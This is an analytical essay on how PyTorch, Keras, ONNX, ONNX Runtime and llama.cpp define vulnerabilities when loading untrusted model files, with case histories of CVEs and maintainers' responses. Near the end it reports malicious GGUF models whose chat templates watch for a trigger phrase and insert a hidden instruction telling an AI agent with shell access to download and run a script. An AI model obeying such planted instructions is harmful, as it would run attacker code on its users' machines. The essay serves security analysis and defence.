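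They also warn of dangers after loading. A sparse array, for example, saves space by storing only the nonzero values and their positions. A crafted file could give positions outside the array. The file may load normally, but if the user's code then builds a sparse array from those positions, it could read or write outside the array's memory. The restricted reader cannot determine how the user's code will use a list of whole numbers.

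"Try to prevent" is a weak commitment, and it's hard to tell from it whether a memory bug counts as a vulnerability. The January advisory came three months after the change, which suggests that it does, but another researcher's experience suggests otherwise.

On 23 December 2025, Inga Cherny of the security company Cato Networks reported a mismatch between declared and actual storage sizes. Cherny writes in *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (2026) that the vendor closed the report as out of scope on 29 January 2026, two days after the advisory that described the same kind of mismatch as a vulnerability.

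"Out of scope" may refer to Meta's reward programme and not to PyTorch's own view of the bug, because the policy sends people to a page run by Meta, PyTorch's original developer, for its reward guidelines and a list of things not to report. Another possible explanation is that Zhou reported the problem first. Cherny doesn't mention the January advisory or name the PyTorch version involved, so it's hard to tell whether version 2.10.0 fixed what Cato found.

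Cherny writes that organisations which follow "every best practice" remain vulnerable. That goes too far, since two practices Cherny recommends, using safetensors and loading models in a sandbox, would help. But Cherny is right on the narrower point that restricting which functions a file can name does not make its array sizes trustworthy.

The promise also applies only to `torch.load`. PyTorch has a separate loader for pt2 files, which store exported models, and OSV's *DEBIAN-CVE-2026-4538* (2026) describes a deserialization flaw in it. The March 2026 record concerns version 2.10.0 and gives the flaw a severity score of 5.3. An exploit was public, and the project knew of the problem but had not responded. A user who has learned that PyTorch now loads files safely by default could easily assume that this covers pt2 files.

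### Keras's safe mode

Keras has a harder task than PyTorch's restricted `weights_only` mode, which has to rebuild little more than arrays. A `.keras` file describes a complete model, which Keras has to turn into working Python objects. Keras also supports Lambda layers, which can contain almost any Python code, and the saved file may include that code in compiled form.

Keras added the `safe_mode` option in version 2.13, and it is on by default. According to the documentation quoted by Digregorio and colleagues, the option determines "whether to disallow unsafe lambda deserialization", and turning it off can lead to arbitrary code execution. This description covers only Lambda code, but a user who reads that loading is dangerous with safe mode off will naturally conclude that it is safe with safe mode on.

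Digregorio's team found no earlier CVEs for safe mode or the `.keras` format. Their research led to the four CVEs below, which Google assigned in 2025. A researcher at the software company JFrog independently reported the file-download flaw.

| CVE | What a crafted file could do with safe mode on | CVSS score | How the Keras maintainers fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1550 | Call Python functions named in the model's JSON | 7.3 | Allowed imports only from trusted modules, mostly Keras's own (version 3.9) |
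| CVE-2025-8747 | Use Keras's own functions to download files | 8.6 | Accepted only objects of a type that Keras is designed to save, and blocked several internal functions |
| CVE-2025-9906 | Use Keras's own functions to turn safe mode off, then run code | 8.6 | The same changes |
| CVE-2025-9905 | Run code from a file in the older HDF5 format | 7.3 | Extended safe mode to HDF5 files (version 3.11.3) |

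Keras's first fix approved whole modules, including its own, and those modules contained functions an attacker could misuse. One of them could turn off safe mode during a load. PyTorch's table approves individual functions and types, which leaves an attacker less to work with. Keras's second fix moved closer to this approach, but Keras still has to allow enough to rebuild a complete model.

The HDF5 flaw was easier to exploit. HDF5 is the format Keras used before `.keras`. If a user loaded an HDF5 file and explicitly asked for safe mode, Keras ignored the request without a warning, so a Lambda layer in the file could run any code its author wanted.

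Digregorio and colleagues reported this to Google's open-source security team, which marked it "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". The team said it would no longer treat safe mode as a "security boundary", a barrier attackers should not be able to cross, and suggested that the name might be a poor one. In a related exchange, Google's staff wrote that "models are code" and that a "truly safe_mode in Python for this isn't really possible".

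Google's team wouldn't treat the behaviour as a security failure, but added that it did not speak for the developers of Keras. The researchers then contacted those developers, who acknowledged the problem and fixed it. Google, acting as a CNA, assigned the CVE.

Keras' security policy doesn't resolve the disagreement. *Security Awareness for users on Security Policy* (2024), the text that the project adopted in February 2024, states that "models can run code" and recommends sandboxing. It warns services that let customers share models that malicious ones can't be reliably detected. Like PyTorch's policy, it doesn't count any topic in its section on secure use as a vulnerability. It doesn't mention safe mode, so users got their expectations from the loading function's documentation and the option's name.

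The name "safe mode" seems to have reassured people. Digregorio and colleagues asked 53 people who had loaded or shared models to rate, from 1 to 10, how comfortable they would be running various short scripts. For Keras, the average rating rose from 4.5 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on, and the number worried about arbitrary code execution fell from 44 to 8. For PyTorch's `weights_only`, the average rose only from 5.9 to 7.0, and the number worried fell from 28 to 13.

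The researchers recruited a small sample through social media and direct contact, so it can't represent all users. The scripts also differed, since PyTorch's required participants to get the model's code separately, and this may explain part of the result. Even so, participants were more comfortable with the mode that Google's security team had stopped treating as a barrier than with the one PyTorch's maintainers called secure. Unlike "weights only," which describes what the software accepts, "safe" describes an outcome the software may not achieve.

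### When a bug becomes a vulnerability

When a stranger's file runs commands as PyTorch loads it, that is documented behavior if `weights_only` is off and a critical vulnerability if it is on. The victim loses the same data either way, so the classification depends on what the maintainers had told users to expect.

PyTorch's tools for distributing work across several machines show what happens when a project doesn't promise safety. The maintainers say in the policy that these tools run whatever work they receive, without checks, and that anyone with access to the network can use them to execute code. GitLab's *PyTorch* includes an advisory about remote code execution through one of them, the RPC framework, which lets one machine call functions on another. The advisory's publisher withdrew it, saying it described known functionality. It is similarly unclear whether CVE-2025-2953, a crash in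 a PyTorch function, counts as a vulnerability. The CVE is disputed, and its record refers to the project's warning about unknown models.

Skops is a library for saving scikit-learn models, and its developers advertise "secure persistence". Digregorio and colleagues found that one of its functions silently switched to unsafe, pickle-based loading when a file was not in the expected format. The flaw received a CVE with a score of 8.4. The developers responded by adding an option, `allow_pickle`, that users have to set before Skops will load a pickle. A malicious pickle can still run code if the user sets that option.

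The Skops change improved security because users now have to choose the dangerous behaviour. But maintainers can also reduce the number of recorded vulnerabilities by changing only the documentation. If the Keras developers had adopted Google's view and declared that safe mode was not a security feature, they could have closed the HDF5 report without changing the code. CVE-2025-9905 would probably not exist, and people who loaded HDF5 files with safe mode on would have remained exposed.

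However, a bug can count as a vulnerability even if it breaks no written promise. Cherny found that several import tools in NVIDIA's NeMo, a framework for building language models, always turned on `trust_remote_code`, the normally disabled option to run a publisher's Python files. NVIDIA accepted the report, and the problem became CVE-2025-33236, with a score of 7.8. Cherny's complaint was that NeMo turned on a dangerous option on the user's behalf without warning, not that NVIDIA had broken a specific promise about untrusted models. CERT/CC's criticism of PyTorch Lightning is similar.

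These cases fit the CVE Program's definition, which covers violations of implicit as well as explicit security policies. They also limit what a project can achieve by rewriting its documentation, because users may reasonably expect some protection that nobody has promised in writing.

Choosing a loading mode by counting CVEs can therefore lead a company to pick the more dangerous one. PyTorch's restricted mode has two serious CVEs, but ordinary pickle loading can run a stranger's code without exploiting any vulnerability.

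## ONNX: the parser should survive any file

PyTorch and Keras offer safe loading as a mode, so the protection depends on which function a user calls and with which option. ONNX's maintainers make a broader commitment in version 1.2 of their Security Assurance Case, from August 2026, which states that ONNX "aims to provide memory-safe parsing of untrusted protobuf bytes". Protobuf (protocol buffers) is the format ONNX uses to store models, so the goal is for the `onnx` package to read any untrusted model file without corrupting memory. By contrast, TensorFlow's policy doesn't count a memory bug as a vulnerability if only a malicious model can trigger it.

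The `onnx` package can meet the standard people expect of a photo viewer more easily than TensorFlow can, because it rarely has to run the operations in a stranger's model. People mostly use it to read, check and rewrite models, which they then run in another program, such as Microsoft's ONNX Runtime.

### What the maintainers promise

The maintainers take responsibility for memory safety when someone parses a malicious file or runs the checker, shape inference or the version converter on it. The checker compares the model with the ONNX specification. Shape inference works out the dimensions of each array without running the model. For example, a layer that multiplies a 1 by 512 array by a 512 by 10 array must produce a 1 by 10 array. The version converter rewrites a model to use older or newer versions of ONNX's operator definitions.

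This covers people whom TensorFlow's policy leaves exposed, such as an engineer who only wants to inspect or convert a stranger's model.

The maintainers exclude resource exhaustion, so users have to guard against it themselves. They also exclude running an untrusted model in the reference runtime, a Python program that ships with the package and executes models. They write that the runtime is "not yet considered safe for production use on untrusted inputs". The word "yet" suggests they might cover it one day.

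The ONNX maintainers offer checking on a "best-effort basis" and warn that a model that passes the checker can still contain operations that break the specification. Loading a file doesn't run the checker, so users have to call it themselves.

The guidance for running models in ONNX's separate security policy is much closer to TensorFlow's. It makes operators responsible for verifying where a model came from, isolating it and limiting the resources it can use.

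### What changed between February and August

ONNX's first draft of the assurance case, from February 2026, differs from the August version on several points.

| Subject | February draft | August version |
|---|---|---|
| Code execution by a malicious model | A threat with critical impact and medium likelihood | No separate entry |
| Memory corruption from a model file | A threat with high impact and medium likelihood | In scope for parsing and the three tools |
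| Resource exhaustion | A threat with medium impact and high likelihood | Out of scope |
| Checking a model against the specification | Automatic on loading | Only on request |
| Unknown fields in a file | Rejected | Kept, so that older software can read newer files |
| Fuzzing | "Not yet" | "Early stage" |

The draft listed dangers without specifying which ones the maintainers would treat as flaws in ONNX. The August version specifies this, which makes it more useful to someone deciding whether to report a bug.

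The maintainers no longer list code execution as a critical threat in its own right, but this narrows their promise less than it might seem. Memory corruption, the most obvious way for an ONNX file to run code through the package, remains in scope, and the maintainers state that the package never launches shell commands. However, the promise doesn't clearly cover a file that gains control through a mistake in ordinary program logic.

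They gave up more on resource exhaustion, the only threat that the draft rated as highly likely. The August version doesn't explain why.

The changes about checking are probably corrections, though the software may have changed within six months. According to the draft, ONNX validated every model it loaded unless the user opted out. Anyone who relied on that might have skipped a check they needed.

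### Model files that name other files

Opening an ONNX model can be unsafe even if the parser is memory-safe, because the model can keep its weights in a separate file. Suppose a website converts customers' models and returns each one as a single file with the weights included. If a customer's model listed the server's password file as its weights file, and the software loaded it, the converted model would contain the passwords.

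The maintainers' promise therefore includes keeping such a path inside the model's folder, and ONNX's document on external data describes four layers of checks that enforce this. ONNX follows any upward steps and folder links in the path and confirms that it ends inside the model's folder. It also refuses a weights file that is a symbolic link (an entry that redirects to another file).

A hard link is more difficult to spot because it is a second name for the same file, not a redirect to it. A sensitive file can therefore appear under an innocent name in the model's folder. ONNX counts the names each file has and refuses any file with more than one.

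The remaining layer is meant to stop an attacker who can change files on the machine from swapping a harmless file for a link after ONNX checks it but before ONNX opens it. On Linux 5.6 and later, ONNX has the operating system enforce the folder limit while opening the file, which leaves no gap. Where no such feature exists, ONNX opens the file and then confirms that it is the intended one.

The protection is less well tested on Windows, where the project's tests for symbolic and hard links don't run. A known fault may also make ONNX reject a legitimate path on disks that ignore capitalization, because the path's capitals don't match.

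ONNX's earlier checks missed several of these tricks. The security company Corgea lists CVE-2026-34446, in which a hard link let a model read arbitrary files, and CVE-2026-34447, in which a symbolic link led outside the folder. Version 1.21.0 fixed another symbolic-link flaw, which Debian's *CVE-2026-27489* classes as a "minor issue" for Debian's stable releases. These flaws are more useful to an attacker when combined with CVE-2026-28500, which let a program silence ONNX's warning about models from unofficial sources, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-28500* (2026).

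### A library that skips the checks by default

The ONNX project also publishes onnx-ir, a library for inspecting and transforming models. It has similar path checks, which use `base_dir`, the folder that external files must stay inside. `base_dir` is empty by default, and onnx-ir skips every check unless the program using the library sets it. ONNX's security document for the library calls this "by design".

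The maintainers give two reasons. A developer who builds a model in code chooses the file paths, so there is no attacker to guard against. The library may also read a model's structure before it knows which folder the model came from, so it can't yet check whether the paths stay inside that folder. Reading the structure doesn't open any external files. The danger arises when a program requests the weights, and the library runs its checks only then.

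These reasons explain why onnx-ir needs to work without a folder, but they don't justify reading external files when no folder is set. The library could refuse to open them until the developer named a folder or turned the checks off. Instead, loading an untrusted model safely depends on the developer having read the document's advice to set `base_dir`, and a user of the finished program can't easily tell whether the developer has read it.

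Even with a folder set, onnx-ir is somewhat more permissive than the main package. It accepts symbolic links that stay within the folder, because people use them to share weights between models. It also leaves a short gap between checking a file and opening it, which the maintainers plan to close.

### File metadata that overwrote an object's properties

Two vulnerabilities from 2026 help show the limits of ONNX's promise. CVE-2026-34445 involves the entries in a model file that tell ONNX how to find external weights. Each entry has a name and a value, such as an offset of 4,096. While loading a model, ONNX copied these entries into a Python object with a function that can set any property by name, without checking for unexpected names. A crafted file could therefore try to overwrite properties that ONNX's developers never meant to expose.

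GitHub's advisory *GHSA-538C-55JV-C5G9* (2026) describes three effects. A stated length of nine petabytes could make a server run out of memory. A negative offset could make ONNX read parts of a file it shouldn't. An attacker could also change the object's type, which "could lead to more complex exploits".

Only the first effect is well supported. According to ONNX's own analysis, a negative offset only causes an error, but a negative length makes the software read a file to its end, past the intended limit. The third effect is doubtful. The notes contain only text, and Python doesn't allow an object's type to be replaced with text, so the attempt should also cause an error. The analysis also found no code that would act on extra properties, and called them a "latent risk" for future code.

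The flaw's main harm is resource exhaustion. It doesn't corrupt memory, because Python manages the program's memory and setting the wrong property doesn't make Python read or write outside it. The August assurance case excludes resource exhaustion, but the advisory appeared on 1 April, when the February draft still listed it as a threat, so the maintainers followed their own terms when they treated the flaw as a vulnerability. It is unclear whether they would publish the same advisory today.

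The fix goes further than the current promise requires. Besides comparing the stated length with the real file, ONNX now accepts only five names and rejects negative numbers. A worse bug of this type would be harder to classify. For example, a bug that let a crafted file overwrite a property controlling a safety check would cause neither memory corruption nor resource exhaustion, and the assurance case doesn't specify how the maintainers would treat it.

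### A crash in the version converter

CVE-2026-44512 is closer to the boundary. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-44512* (2026), describes a crash when the converter processes Upsample, an operation that enlarges an array. The converter looks up the dimensions of the operation's first input without checking that the input exists. If a crafted model provides no inputs, the program follows a null pointer, an address with no valid data, and the operating system stops the program. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44512* (2026) reports that a 107-byte file is enough to cause the crash, and mentions a separate report of the same mistake in another part of the converter.

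The bug is in scope even though its effect is denial of service. ONNX promises memory safety during version conversion, and this program tries to read an address outside the memory it set aside. The exclusion covers resource exhaustion, but a 107-byte file causes this crash immediately, without exhausting any resources.

The first reading fits the assurance case's wording better, and it matches what the maintainers did, since they published an advisory and fixed the bug in version 1.22.0. There is some support for the opposite reading. The assurance case puts "DoS" in brackets after "resource exhaustion", so a maintainer could argue that it excludes every kind of denial of service. Its list of memory errors that the project works to prevent also omits null pointers.

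An attacker is unlikely to gain more than a crash. *CVE-2026-44512*, from the Linux company Red Hat, notes that null pointers can lead to code execution in rare circumstances, when privileged code can access memory at address zero. Neither Red Hat nor the official record lists any effect from this bug on the secrecy or integrity of data.

Another bug in the same converter is harder to dispute. When the converter processes Gemm, a form of matrix multiplication, it may look up an array's second dimension without checking that the array has two. GitLab's *CVE-2026-63632* (2026) describes a read of 16 bytes beyond the end of a 48-byte block. In the version people normally install, the read is silent and the program may keep running.

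The more clearly a bug breaks the promise, the lower its severity score. The metadata flaw scores 8.6 and the Upsample crash 5.5, while Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-63632* (2026) gives the silent read 3.3. CVSS rates likely effects, and a short stray read usually does less damage than a stopped server. The scores also depend on assumptions about how the file arrives. The 8.6 is for an attack over a network that needs no action from the victim, whereas the other two scores are for someone opening a file on their own machine. Red Hat assumes a network attack for the Upsample crash as well, and this alone raises the crash's score to 6.5.

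### The testing behind the promise

ONNX's developers use automated tools to search the source code for suspicious patterns. They also run their tests with sanitizers, which detect errors in a running program, such as a read beyond the end of an array. But a sanitizer can only detect an error that happens during a test. The Gemm bug had been in the package since version 1.3.0 and the Upsample bug since 1.9.0, presumably because no test had used a model with those faults.

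Fuzzing is better at producing such models, and ONNX has only recently started it. The assurance case lists fuzzing programs for the model loader, the checker, shape inference, the converter and the external-data code, so they reach every part that the memory-safety promise covers. They do not yet test the reference runtime.

The maintainers made their promise before this testing had matured, and bugs keep appearing in the functions the promise covers. Besides the two converter bugs, OSV's *CVE-2026-14647* (2026), published in July, describes an out-of-bounds read in shape inference. "Aims to provide" is therefore the right wording. The promise is most useful as a commitment to treat such failures as vulnerabilities. ONNX may well receive more CVEs as its fuzzing improves, even if the code is getting safer.

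### ONNX Runtime makes no such promise

People often say "ONNX" when they mean ONNX Runtime, but the assurance case covers only the `onnx` package, and the February draft explicitly excluded ONNX Runtime. If a user checks a stranger's model with `onnx` and then runs it in ONNX Runtime, the run is covered by ONNX Runtime's own policy instead.

On the ONNX Runtime website, Microsoft makes users responsible for testing and validating every model they use. Microsoft says the software will check that a model follows the ONNX specification, but warns that a malicious model could still waste memory or computing power. It recommends inspecting models from untrusted sources and trying them in "a safe environment" before using them in production.

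That advice concerns untrusted models, but it doesn't cover whether memory corruption caused by one counts as a vulnerability. Microsoft's general security policy doesn't settle the question either. In the standard text it puts in its code repositories, Microsoft asks people to report anything that meets its own definition of a security vulnerability. That text applies to all kinds of software and has no specific rule for model files.

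The developers' descriptions of their fixes are more informative, and they regularly treat crafted-model bugs as security problems. ONNX Runtime's *security fix for transpose optimizer* addresses a division by zero that a malicious model can cause while the software rearranges the graph to run faster. The only effect is a crash, yet the developers call it a "denial-of-service (DoS) vulnerability". ONNX Runtime 1.24.3, from March 2026, lists among its security fixes one for memory corruption from "maliciously crafted" adapters, small files that modify a model's behaviour.

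Some of these bugs did not require anyone to run the model. ONNX Runtime's *Fix heap OOB write in EmbedLayerNormalizationShapeInference* describes a write outside allocated memory while a model was loading. Other bugs could leak data. In August 2026, the developers fixed one in the part of ONNX Runtime that uses DirectML, Microsoft's system for running models on graphics processors. ONNX Runtime's *Validate constant tensor byte size in DML OnnxTensorWrapper* gives the example of a stored value labeled as an eight-byte number but containing only one byte. The software read the other seven bytes from adjacent memory, which on a shared server might hold someone else's data, and they appeared in the model's output.

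However, a "security" label doesn't always lead to a CVE. *pypi onnxruntime 1.25.0* gives a CVE number for a fix in minimatch, an outside library, but none for the division-by-zero crash in the same list. In February 2026, the security company Aikido (2026) listed a null pointer crash caused by a crafted model in ONNX Runtime and marked it "Pre-CVE", although the closely similar Upsample crash received a CVE. The labels can also be unreliable. A language model wrote the notes for ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, which put more than a dozen memory and overflow fixes under "Security and Reliability Hardening", and the developers verified only the list of contributors.

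Microsoft has been firmer about external data. In December 2025, *Address security issue of loading arbitrary files as external data* (yuslepukhin, 2025) made ONNX Runtime reject paths that lead outside a model's folder. This broke many ordinary downloads, because Hugging Face's software keeps files in a shared cache and fills each model's folder with links to them, which the new check rejected. When users complained, the developer, yuslepukhin, replied that "reverting is not an option" and offered to let them list permitted folders. ONNX Runtime 1.24.2 restored support for the Hugging Face cache in February 2026.

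ONNX Runtime's developers then fixed a gap like the one in onnx-ir, treating it as a security concern. According to *Fix validation for external data paths for models loaded from bytes*, the software hadn't properly checked paths when a program supplied a model from memory without naming a folder. The maintainers of onnx-ir, by contrast, documented similar behaviour as a design choice.

Custom operators carry a different risk. An ONNX file can name an operator that ONNX Runtime doesn't include, but it can't supply the operator's code. In the example in ONNX Runtime's *onnxruntime_extensions.md*, the user provides the path to a separate library that contains the operators. If a stranger publishes both a model and the library it needs, anyone who installs the library is running the stranger's code, and no check on the model file will make that safe. Microsoft's advice on untrusted models doesn't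 mention this case.

ONNX's promise doesn't cover parsers written by other companies either. TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running models quickly on its graphics processors, copied data from ONNX files into a fixed amount of memory without properly checking how long the data was. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA TensorRT ONNX File Parsing Heap-based Buffer Overflow Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) reports that an attacker could use this flaw to run code on the machine of anyone who opened a malicious file.

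## llama.cpp: a covered parser and uncovered untrusted models

ONNX's maintainers separate reading a model file, which they want to be safe, from running the model, which they largely leave to the user's judgement. llama.cpp's maintainers have not separated the two clearly. Their security policy lists the code that reads GGUF files as a part of the project where a bug can count as a vulnerability. But it also excludes the topic of untrusted models, and an attack on the GGUF code would normally use an untrusted model.

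This affects many people who have never installed llama.cpp directly. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) lists Ollama, LM Studio, Jan and GPT4All among the programs built on it. llama.cpp is written in C and C++ with manual memory management, so one missing check on a number from a file can corrupt memory in any of those programs.

### What changed in January 2026

On 11 January 2026, a developer who goes by ngxson proposed a new version of the policy in a pull request (a proposed change that other developers review) titled *security: narrow down the scope of what we consider a vulnerability* (2026). Another developer approved it the same day.

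Debian's archive holds copies of the llama.cpp policy from shortly before the change and from a few weeks after it. They differ as follows, though some of the differences may come from other edits in those weeks.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Code where a bug can count as a vulnerability | Not specified | The folders `src`, `ggml` and `gguf-py`, and most of the server |
| Untrusted models | Excluded as a topic | Excluded as a topic |
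| Denial of service | No rule for the server | Excluded for the server |
| Evidence | No specific requirement | A working proof of concept |
| Use of AI | Allowed if the reporter discloses it and checks the report by hand | Allowed only as an aid; no reports written entirely by AI |
| How to report | Privately, with at least 90 days for a fix | The same for covered code; as a public issue for everything else |

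The three folders contain nearly all the code that handles the structure of a GGUF file. The main parser is in `ggml`, along with the code that does the model's arithmetic. The code in `src` builds a working model from what the parser reads, and `gguf-py` is a set of Python tools for GGUF files.

A proof of concept is a script or file that triggers the bug. A file that reliably crashes llama.cpp would presumably be enough, so this requirement is much easier to meet than TensorFlow's, which is an exploit against one of Alphabet's own models. The exclusion for denial of service is listed only for the server, so it doesn't exclude reports of crashes in the GGUF parser.

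### Two ways to read the exclusion

Just below the list of covered code, the maintainers write that they consider "none of the topics" under the heading "Using llama.cpp securely" to be vulnerabilities. The first of these topics is untrusted models, which include any model from an unknown developer.

Taken literally, this removes most of the coverage the list seems to offer. Suppose a school runs a well-known chat model for its pupils. If a pupil's prompt makes the code in `ggml` write outside its memory, the bug counts as a vulnerability, but the same failure doesn't count if it comes from a crafted GGUF file that the pupil persuaded a teacher to load. llama.cpp's position would then be close to TensorFlow's, which counts an attack only if it comes through a benign model.

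The exclusion could also be narrower. The maintainers warn people to be careful when "running untrusted models", and they may have meant only that they aren't responsible for what such a model does when everything works as designed. Under this reading, users would be responsible for dealing with a chatbot that gives harmful advice, but the maintainers would still be responsible for a parser that writes outside its memory.

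The policy's list includes `gguf-py`, which favours this narrower exclusion. These tools do little except read and write GGUF files, so an attacker can hardly reach them except through a file. If crafted files never counted, there would be little reason to list the folder.

The other detail is how the maintainers treat llama-server, the project's web server. "Using llama.cpp securely" also tells people not to use it on an untrusted network. If every topic under that heading were excluded literally, no attack from such a network would count. But the maintainers also exclude particular parts of the server, including features "not recommended for use in untrusted environments", which would be unnecessary if the whole server were already excluded in such environments.

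The literal reading also has some support. The maintainers recommend a sandbox to protect users from "potentially malicious code", but a GGUF file normally contains no code that could affect the rest of the computer. A sandbox would therefore mainly protect against bugs in llama.cpp itself, which suggests that the maintainers expect users to guard against such bugs.

llama.cpp's maintainers may have borrowed the wording. PyTorch and Keras have nearly the same exclusion in their policies, and llama.cpp's advice on running several customers' models closely resembles TensorFlow's. In those frameworks, a model can contain instructions to execute, so treating the whole model as the user's risk makes more sense. Borrowing from policies written for another kind of software would explain why the wording fits GGUF so badly.

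On balance, the policy makes more sense if it covers parser bugs. But a researcher deciding whether to spend a week on a report could not be sure of that from the policy's text alone. The maintainers' past decisions are a better guide.

### How the maintainers have handled GGUF bugs

The GGUF parser has had memory bugs for years. In January 2024, the researcher Neil Archibald reported that the library performed "insufficient validation on the input file", which caused several of them. According to Willison, in *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*, the developers learned of the bugs on 23 January and had patches in place on the 29th. Debian lists five CVEs numbered in 2024 for buffer overflows in the GGUF library. (A buffer is a block of reserved memory, and an overflow is a write past its end.)

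Two more CVEs followed in the summer of 2025. CVE-2025-49847 concerned the vocabulary, the list of text fragments that a model can read and produce. llama.cpp converted each fragment's length to a number type too small for very large values, so a huge length could become negative. A negative length is smaller than any buffer size, so it passed the length check and the text overflowed the buffer.

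CVE-2025-53630 was a flaw in the parser. When llama.cpp calculated how much memory to reserve, the result could wrap round to a small number, and the program would then read or write outside the block it had reserved. The project issued an advisory and a fix, and OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) gives the flaw a score of 8.9.

Debian filed both bugs as "grave", one of the highest severities in its bug tracker. Its two reports, *llama.cpp* (2025) on the vocabulary flaw and another with the same title on the parser flaw, describe what each bug can do and don't discuss whether users should trust their models. Debian distributes llama.cpp to people who may never read the project's security policy, so it has good reason to judge a bug by its effects.

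The parser fix was slow to reach everyone. llama.cpp includes its own copy of ggml, which other programs use as a separate library. A Debian maintainer found that the developers had fixed the copy inside llama.cpp but not yet the separate library. The newest llama.cpp also didn't build with the old ggml, so Debian couldn't update llama.cpp alone. The maintainer planned to ask the developers to update both automatically whenever somebody reported a CVE, though this wouldn't cover bugs that had no CVE.

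The fix also missed a similar overflow in the same file, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) describes. With a crafted model, an attacker could write at least 528 bytes of their own data past the end of a buffer.

Another 2026 flaw, CVE-2026-33298, affected the function that calculates an array's size in bytes. With certain dimensions, the calculation overflowed and the function returned a size that was too small. In an example from GCVE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026), it returned 4 megabytes for an array that needed exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes). The file passed llama.cpp's checks because they relied on the false size, and the program corrupted memory when it later processed the array.

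The dates suggest that the maintainers did not take their new policy to mean that a crafted model never reveals a vulnerability. Debian's copy of llama.cpp build 8064 already includes the January changes that narrowed the policy. The fix for CVE-2026-27940, a memory bug in the GGUF parser, arrived later, in build 8146. The record for CVE-2026-33298 also appeared after the change, on 24 March.

Similar bugs keep appearing as the project grows. In late November 2026, Debian's *llama.cpp* status page listed CVE-2026-133710, a flaw in the code for a single model architecture that was fixed in build 12556. A crafted file could specify layer counts that overflowed when multiplied, so the total passed the check and llama.cpp wrote past the end of its list of layers. Each new architecture adds code to read its own settings from the file, so even a perfect general parser would not prevent this kind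 of mistake.

Some reported bugs have not gone through advisories and CVEs. *Security Advisory* (2026), posted to the public mailing list oss-security on 15 May 2026, describes six problems in the GGUF parsers. It reports that they were found and published on the same day. None had a CVE number, though the posting labelled one a candidate.

That candidate was a missing upper limit on alignment, a setting that determines where the weights start. The author called it critical, but the overflow occurs only on 32-bit systems, which few people use to run language models. Another entry concerns the parser's acceptance of text up to a gigabyte long, which is a resource exhaustion issue. A third, more straightforward entry concerns the Python tools, which lacked the C++ parser's limit of four dimensions per array, so a tiny file could make them try to read about 32 gigabytes. The January list included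 `gguf-py`, so that report at least concerned covered code.

### The small program inside a GGUF file

The chat template is the one obvious weakness in the case for treating a GGUF file as data. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes it as "a small Jinja2 program". The runtime applies the template before each reply, and the template can contain conditions that treat some messages differently from others.

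What a template can do depends on the software that interprets it. llama-cpp-python, a separate project that lets Python programs use llama.cpp, once used the Jinja library to render templates without a sandbox. This let a template reach Python's functions, so a GGUF file could run commands on the user's computer without corrupting any memory. The project's developers fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-34359, by switching to Jinja's sandboxed mode. The same file would have been far less dangerous in llama.cpp, which interprets templates in C++ without Python.

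A restricted template can still do harm, because it controls what the model reads. In November 2026, Düzgün scanned about 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models. Three had templates that checked the user's message for a trigger phrase and, if they found it, inserted a fake instruction telling an AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. The user never saw this instruction in the chat window.

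The other two models carried a Windows trojan that gives an attacker remote control, stored after the weights. llama.cpp reads only the parts of a file that the header points to, so it ignored the extra data and the models worked normally. The publisher later changed the templates so that the models began their answers with a command that would start the trojan if the user copied and ran it. The safetensors loader would have rejected a file with unused data at the end, though a safetensors model can come with a hostile template in a separate file.

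Five models are a tiny share of 3.27 million. Düzgün's figure of 2,428 is Hugging Face's count of downloads, not of people or victims, despite the title. After a download, somebody still had to run the command or give an agent the means to run it. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November.

These attacks fit the exclusion for untrusted models well and should not be treated as vulnerabilities in llama.cpp. The program applied the template as its format requires and could not distinguish a useful instruction from a hostile one. No memory check would have stopped the attacks, because the harm came from the template's instructions.

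The January policy has an odd gap. A memory bug in the code that reads a table of numbers can count as a vulnerability, but the policy treats one in the interpreter, which runs templates that are programs written by strangers, as an ordinary issue. Debian's *CVE-2026-18581* describes a malformed template that crashes llama.cpp. The faulty code is in the `common` folder, which isn't on the list of covered code. The known bug only causes a crash and requires local access, so the gap has done little harm so far. According to the record, the project had received a public report but had not responded.

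### Cyera's ten flaws

The worst dispute over llama.cpp's handling of reports involves Tokarev and Itach of the security company Cyera. They began reporting flaws through GitHub's private advisories in July 2025. By their account, the maintainers closed several of the advisories without fixing anything. In October 2025, the researchers asked MITRE, which runs the CVE Program, for identifiers. They followed up for months, but MITRE never assigned any.

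They then went to VulnCheck, a security company that is also a CNA. VulnCheck reserved ten CVEs in May 2026. When the researchers checked llama.cpp again on 1 June, five of the ten flaws were still unpatched. The records became public in August, as Lutra Security's *llama.cpp b4882–b9058 Buffer Overflow in KV Cache State Restore* (2026) shows for one of them. Cyera published its own account the next day, with patches for those five flaws.

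Cyera's researchers examined three areas, including GGUF metadata, but most of the ten flaws they found have nothing to do with model files.

| What an attacker needs to influence | CVEs | What goes wrong | State on 1 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to llama-server | CVE-2026-43628, 43631 and 43632 | The server reads outside a buffer or uses memory it has already freed | All unpatched |
| Files that store the state of a conversation | CVE-2026-43629 and 43630 | llama.cpp writes or reads past the end of a buffer | 43629 unpatched, 43630 patched |
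| Values that another program passes to llama.cpp | CVE-2026-43627 | llama.cpp reserves too little memory | Unpatched |
| An Android app that uses the project's old sample code | CVE-2026-43622, 70638, 70639 and 70640 | Several memory errors, one of them through a model file | Old code removed in December 2025 |

The exception is CVE-2026-70639, which Red Hat's *CVE-2026-70639 llama.cpp* (2026) describes as a denial of service that a malicious model file can cause in the Android code. CVE-2026-43630 also involves a file, but it is a saved state that llama.cpp itself would normally have written. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43630 llama.cpp* (2026) classes that flaw as an information leak through an out-of-bounds read. Someone who downloads a GGUF file and chats with the model on a laptop is at little risk from the other nine.

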